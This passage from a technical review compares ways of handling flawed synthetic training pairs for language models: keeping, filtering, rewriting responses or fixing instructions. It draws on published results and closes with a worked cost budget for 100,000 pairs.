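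Part of the gain may come from longer training. Every student made five passes over its dataset, so the one with 150,000 pairs trained for more than three times as many steps as the one with 45,000. In the equal-size comparison, the strictest filter may have raised accuracy and lowered difficulty by about the same amount, because problems on which three solutions agree are probably easier than average.

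The researchers conclude from the last two rows that accuracy matters when the number of problems is the same. However, the more accurate solutions did better only on GSM8K (86.4 against 84.8). On the harder MATH problems, the first solutions were 0.2 points ahead. The researchers used first solutions for all their later datasets, which takes a third as much solving.

Their solvability filter did badly because it rejected many solvable problems. When they ran it on 500 human-written problems from the MATH test set, it rejected 30% as unsolvable, including 14% of those at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 49% of those at the hardest. Any developer can repeat this test by running a filter on instructions known to be sound and counting the rejections.

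They also replaced each model in turn, using 50,000 problems:

| Problem writer | Solution writer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.5 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 85.1 | 49.3 |

Replacing the model that wrote the solutions lowered the MATH score by 7.1 points, while replacing the model that wrote the problems lowered it by 1.5. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the response writer matters more than the instruction writer. That seems right for hard mathematics, but on GSM8K both replacements raised the score slightly. Seegmiller and colleagues also didn't match the two replacements for quality, so the larger drop on MATH may be due to a weaker replacement for the solution writer.

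### Reasoning traces and unfinished code

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, also decided to keep everything. For each subject, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 long answers. Each filter removed some of them, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 31,600 of the rest. The unfiltered run used all 63,200. These are the results for the mathematics data, averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science:

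| Answer filter | Answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Random choice | 31,600 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| No non-English answers | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 |

The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5, so the first four rows are hard to tell apart. Verification scored 1.6 points lower overall than a random selection of the same size, and 3.4 points lower on the mathematics tests. The verifier may have been more likely to accept easy answers, though Guha and colleagues didn't test this. For code and science too, no filter clearly beat keeping everything, so they didn't filter the answers in the final dataset of 1.2 million pairs.

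This result is weaker evidence for coverage than it looks, because twice as much data raised the score by only 0.3 points, so the student model can't have been very short of answers. It is better evidence that checking a strong model's answers for correctness may achieve nothing.

Filtering the questions did help. For code, Guha and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, and for mathematics and science they kept those that got the longest responses from a model. In code and mathematics, these filters beat choosing questions at random by 4 to 6 points. Both filters favour hard questions, whereas a correctness filter tends to favour easy ones.

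An older test by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Magicoder*, is only weak evidence for keeping bad data. In late 2023 they had GPT-3.5 write programming problems with solutions, using a few lines of open-source code as inspiration. Some solutions were unfinished, with placeholders in place of code. Removing those cut the dataset from 75,000 to 68,000 pairs and lowered the student's score on the HumanEval+ benchmark from 55.5% to 54.9%, a difference of one problem out of 164.

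### Experiments in which filtering paid

*VeriSciQA* (2025) tested two filters on model-written questions about figures in scientific papers. The first used only text, and in the second a model also checked the image. The researchers trained on 20,272 pairs from each stage. Unfiltered pairs lowered the average benchmark score by 0.37%, pairs that had passed the text filter raised it by 0.24%, and pairs that had passed both raised it by 2.05%. Only about 36% of the pairs that passed the text filter also passed the image filter.

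Because the comparison holds the size fixed, it doesn't show whether the full text-filtered set, which is 2.7 times as large, would have done as well. That seems doubtful, since 20,272 pairs of that quality barely helped.

Discarding failed attempts has had mixed results in training command-line agents. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a teacher model attempted two sets of generated tasks, and a verifier checked whether each attempt succeeded. On the easier set, dropping the failures cut the data from 35,100 records to 25,400 and changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4. On the harder set, it cut the data from 7,100 records to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. The published uncertainties are two to three points, so even the second gain could be due to chance. If it is, dropping the failures still halves the compute needed to train on the harder set.

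*$S^3$-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that searches for information, and compares verified with unverified synthetic questions. The model trained with unverified questions did worse, which the paper attributes to noisy and unsolvable questions. Even with verification, a model trained on synthetic questions without the original data made no progress.

### Why the results disagree

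The error rate partly explains why filtering helps in some cases and not in others. When the response writer is good, a filter finds few errors and mostly removes sound pairs, which may have happened with DeepSeek-R1's answers. By contrast, filtering the traces of Yuan and colleagues' weakest writer improved results by 17 points.

The kind of error probably matters more. A wrong solution in *FLAMES* is still a page of mostly valid algebra, but a bad pair in *VeriSciQA* may give a short answer that the figure doesn't support, which teaches the student to answer without looking at the figure and contains nothing else useful enough to offset that. A developer should assume a negative $v$ for such pairs, including those with an invented accreditation body or a made-up departure time for the ferry.

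The choice also depends on whether the developer has a limited supply of pairs or can easily write more. Seegmiller and colleagues started from a fixed number of generated problems, so they did not replace the ones they discarded. *VeriSciQA* fixes the number of training pairs instead, so discarding only adds the work of writing more. For a developer who can easily write new pairs, the relevant results are in the equal-size column of the *FLAMES* table, where the strictest filter neither helped nor hurt.

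The decision to keep doubtful pairs can reverse when the training method changes. Wrong traces used for fine-tuning may still contain good steps, but a wrong reference answer in reinforcement learning contains none, so results from fine-tuning on wrong traces don't justify keeping doubtful references.

Filters also differ in strictness. Gureja and colleagues cite an earlier 2025 study in which using model-written tests to filter code brought no improvement over unfiltered data. They argue for "calibrated verification", which is neither too lenient nor too strict.

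### When a perfect check is too strict

Even a check that never makes a mistake can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, proved this for linear regression. The model is a list of $d$ coefficients estimated from $n$ real measurements. It answers $m$ new questions, with random noise of size $\tilde\sigma$ added to each answer, much as a language model samples with randomness. A verifier with access to the truth accepts an answer if its error is at most $\delta$. The model is then refitted to the accepted answers.

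Adding noise to the model's answers doesn't help without a verifier, because the model keeps its original error, of order $d/n$, and the noise makes it slightly worse. A verifier makes the noise useful, because the noise sometimes cancels the model's error and the verifier keeps the answers where it does. If the threshold $\delta$ is well below the noise level $\tilde\sigma$ and enough answers survive, the inherited error shrinks in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, so halving the threshold cuts that part of the error by a factor of sixteen.

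The benefit disappears when the noise is smaller than both the threshold and the model's error. The noise then cancels hardly any mistakes, so the verifier mainly accepts answers to questions the model could already answer. Training on these answers teaches the model little, and the inherited error stays near $d/n$ however strict the threshold is.

Strictness can also backfire when training updates only $s$ of the $d$ coefficients and freezes the rest, as a rough analogue of methods that fine-tune a small part of a language model. The frozen coefficients keep their mistakes, and these disturb the new estimates like noise that no threshold can remove. When the added noise is larger than the model's own error and the threshold is smaller, the random part of the final error is of order

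$$\frac{s\,\tilde\sigma}{m}\left(\delta + \frac{d-s}{n\,\delta}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets falls as the threshold tightens, because the accepted answers are more accurate. The second term rises, because fewer answers remain to average out the frozen mistakes. The two terms balance at a threshold of about $\sqrt{(d-s)/n}$, and a stricter threshold makes the model worse.

None of these numbers carries over to language models, and the analysis covers a model that learns from its own answers rather than a stronger model's. But a similar mechanism operates in *FLAMES*, where requiring three matching solutions also selects questions that are easy for the solver. A developer can check for this by comparing the mix of topics and difficulty before and after filtering, and sample more varied responses before tightening the threshold.

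### Writing a new response

If the instruction is sound, the obvious repair is to have a better model write a new response. The student model in Self-Instruct improved after a stronger model rewrote the responses. Seegmiller and colleagues applied the same repair to five public mathematics datasets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write one new solution for each distinct problem. They then trained the same student model on the old and new versions.

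| Dataset | Pairs before and after | Original responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrcaMath | 200,000 | 46.1 | 53.8 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 600,000 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| ScaleQuest | 1 million | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| MetaMathQA | 400,000 → 150,000 | 45.2 | 54.4 |
| MMIQC | 1 million → 220,000 | 45.4 | 56.5 |

The last two datasets improved by 9 and 11 points while losing most of their pairs. ScaleQuest barely changed, probably because an earlier version of the same Qwen model had written its original solutions. Its score on olympiad problems fell from 27.6 to 25.0. A new response is worth generating only if the new writer is clearly better than the old one. Nobody counted the errors before and after, so some of the gains may come from a clearer style rather than fewer errors.

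Guha and colleagues improved scores more by changing the model that wrote the responses than by using any answer filter. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B raised the average score by 1.9 points for the code data and 2.6 for the mathematics data, even though QwQ-32B scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the benchmarks.

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) describes a procedure that suits repair. The model writing the responses was given the known answer and had up to three attempts to produce a response that a script marked correct. Even with this check, the choice of response writer and prompt made a large difference to the student model's score on some tasks. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, a Qwen2.5-7B student scored 45.7% after training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers and 33.9% after training on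 GPT-4o responses written with a different prompt. On grade-school mathematics and algebra, the best and worst choices gave scores less than two points apart.

One proposed way to choose the writer is to have each candidate answer about 50 questions, then pick the one to whose responses the student assigns the highest probability after being shown an example of its own style. This method beat the best single writer by 0.66 points on average. Such a trial is practical for a developer about to repair 20,000 responses.

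The retry loop needs a trustworthy answer to check against, which most chains don't have. If the stored answer is wrong, a writer model that can see it may well produce reasoning that supports the same wrong result.

### Changing the instruction instead

A new response can't supply the departure time missing from the ferry question. A developer can add "leaves at 9:40" to the question and generate a new response, or add the time that the existing response assumed. If that response says that the ferry leaves at 9:00 and arrives at 9:46, adding the 9:00 departure to the question makes the pair sound without a new response. This repair takes the least work, but it is possible only when the response states what it assumed. The developer can also leave the question unchanged and replace the answer with a request for the departure time.

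*MathDebugger* found that models don't repair questions reliably, so a rewritten instruction has to go through the checks again together with its response. It also helps to compare its difficulty with the original's, because the easiest way to resolve a contradiction is to delete the condition that made the problem interesting.

### Checking and rewriting every answer

The third kind of repair sends every pair to a labeller that checks the answer and rewrites it if necessary. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* uses such a labeller in repeated rounds. In each round, the student writes 2,000 instructions aimed at its weak skills and answers each one ten times. The pipeline keeps 500 instructions whose answers disagree moderately, and GPT-5 mini verifies and rewrites an answer for each. A fresh copy of the original student then trains on human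 data plus the pairs from every round so far.

After five rounds, the student models averaged 0.7 to 1.0 points higher across four benchmarks than with the human data alone. A simpler method based on Self-Instruct used the same labeller and also added 500 pairs a round, but all five students scored slightly lower than with the human data alone, evidently because verified answers didn't make up for badly chosen instructions.

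Every synthetic method in the study used the labeller, so the results can't show whether rewriting is better than discarding. The published breakdown of running time is 10% for writing instructions, 12% for selecting them and 78% for fine-tuning, with no separate figure for the labeller's calls.

A labeller that rewrites everything will also spoil some sound pairs. If it fixes a share $c$ of the mismatched pairs and breaks a share $h$ of the sound ones, the new error rate is

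$$e' = e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,h$$

which is an improvement only if $e$ is above $h/(c+h)$. A labeller that fixes half of the bad pairs and breaks 5% of the good ones helps when the original error rate is above 9%. Below that it does net harm, and several datasets in recent audits are below it. Sending the labeller only the pairs that a separate check has flagged avoids most of this damage.

### A budget for 100,000 pairs

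Suppose a chain has produced 100,000 pairs and an audit finds that 20% are mismatched, 8,000 because of the instruction and 12,000 because of the response. A checker costs $0.002 per pair, catches 70% of each kind of mismatch and passes 90% of the sound pairs. It flags 14,000 mismatched pairs and 8,000 sound ones.

The figures in this example are invented, but a developer can replace them with measured ones. A stronger model can write a new response for $0.03. It correctly answers 85% of the sound instructions in flagged pairs and points out the flaw in 30% of the broken ones. A new pair from the original chain costs $0.01, plus the cost of checking it.

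| Choice | Pairs in the dataset | Sound pairs | Error rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% | $0 |
| Discard the flagged pairs | 78,000 | 72,000 | 7.7% | $200 |
| Repair the flagged pairs | 100,000 | 87,600 | 12.4% | $860 |
| Repair, check again, discard what fails | 94,000 | 86,100 | 8.4% | $904 |
| Discard, then write and check new pairs | 93,200 | 86,100 | 7.7% | $434 |

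Keeping everything gives 8,000 more sound pairs and 14,000 more mismatched pairs than discarding. By the rule at the start of the section, keeping is better than discarding if $v$ is above −0.57. The failed solutions in *FLAMES* meet that condition, but invented facts and wrong references that the student is likely to match might not.

Repair without a second check produces the most sound pairs but leaves an error rate of 12.4%, mainly because new responses can't fix most of the broken instructions. The second check removes many of these for only $44. Its benefit will be smaller than the table shows if the checker and the stronger model miss the same errors.

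At these prices, writing new pairs is cheaper than repair, at 1.7 cents for each additional sound pair compared with about 5 cents. Repair becomes cheaper only when a new pair costs more than about 3.4 cents to write. That can happen with long agent tasks, or when the instructions come from real users and no more are available. The table also treats all sound pairs as equally valuable. New pairs have to pass the same checker, so if it rejects hard questions, the new pairs will be easier than the ones they replace, while repair may keep some of the hard questions already in the dataset.
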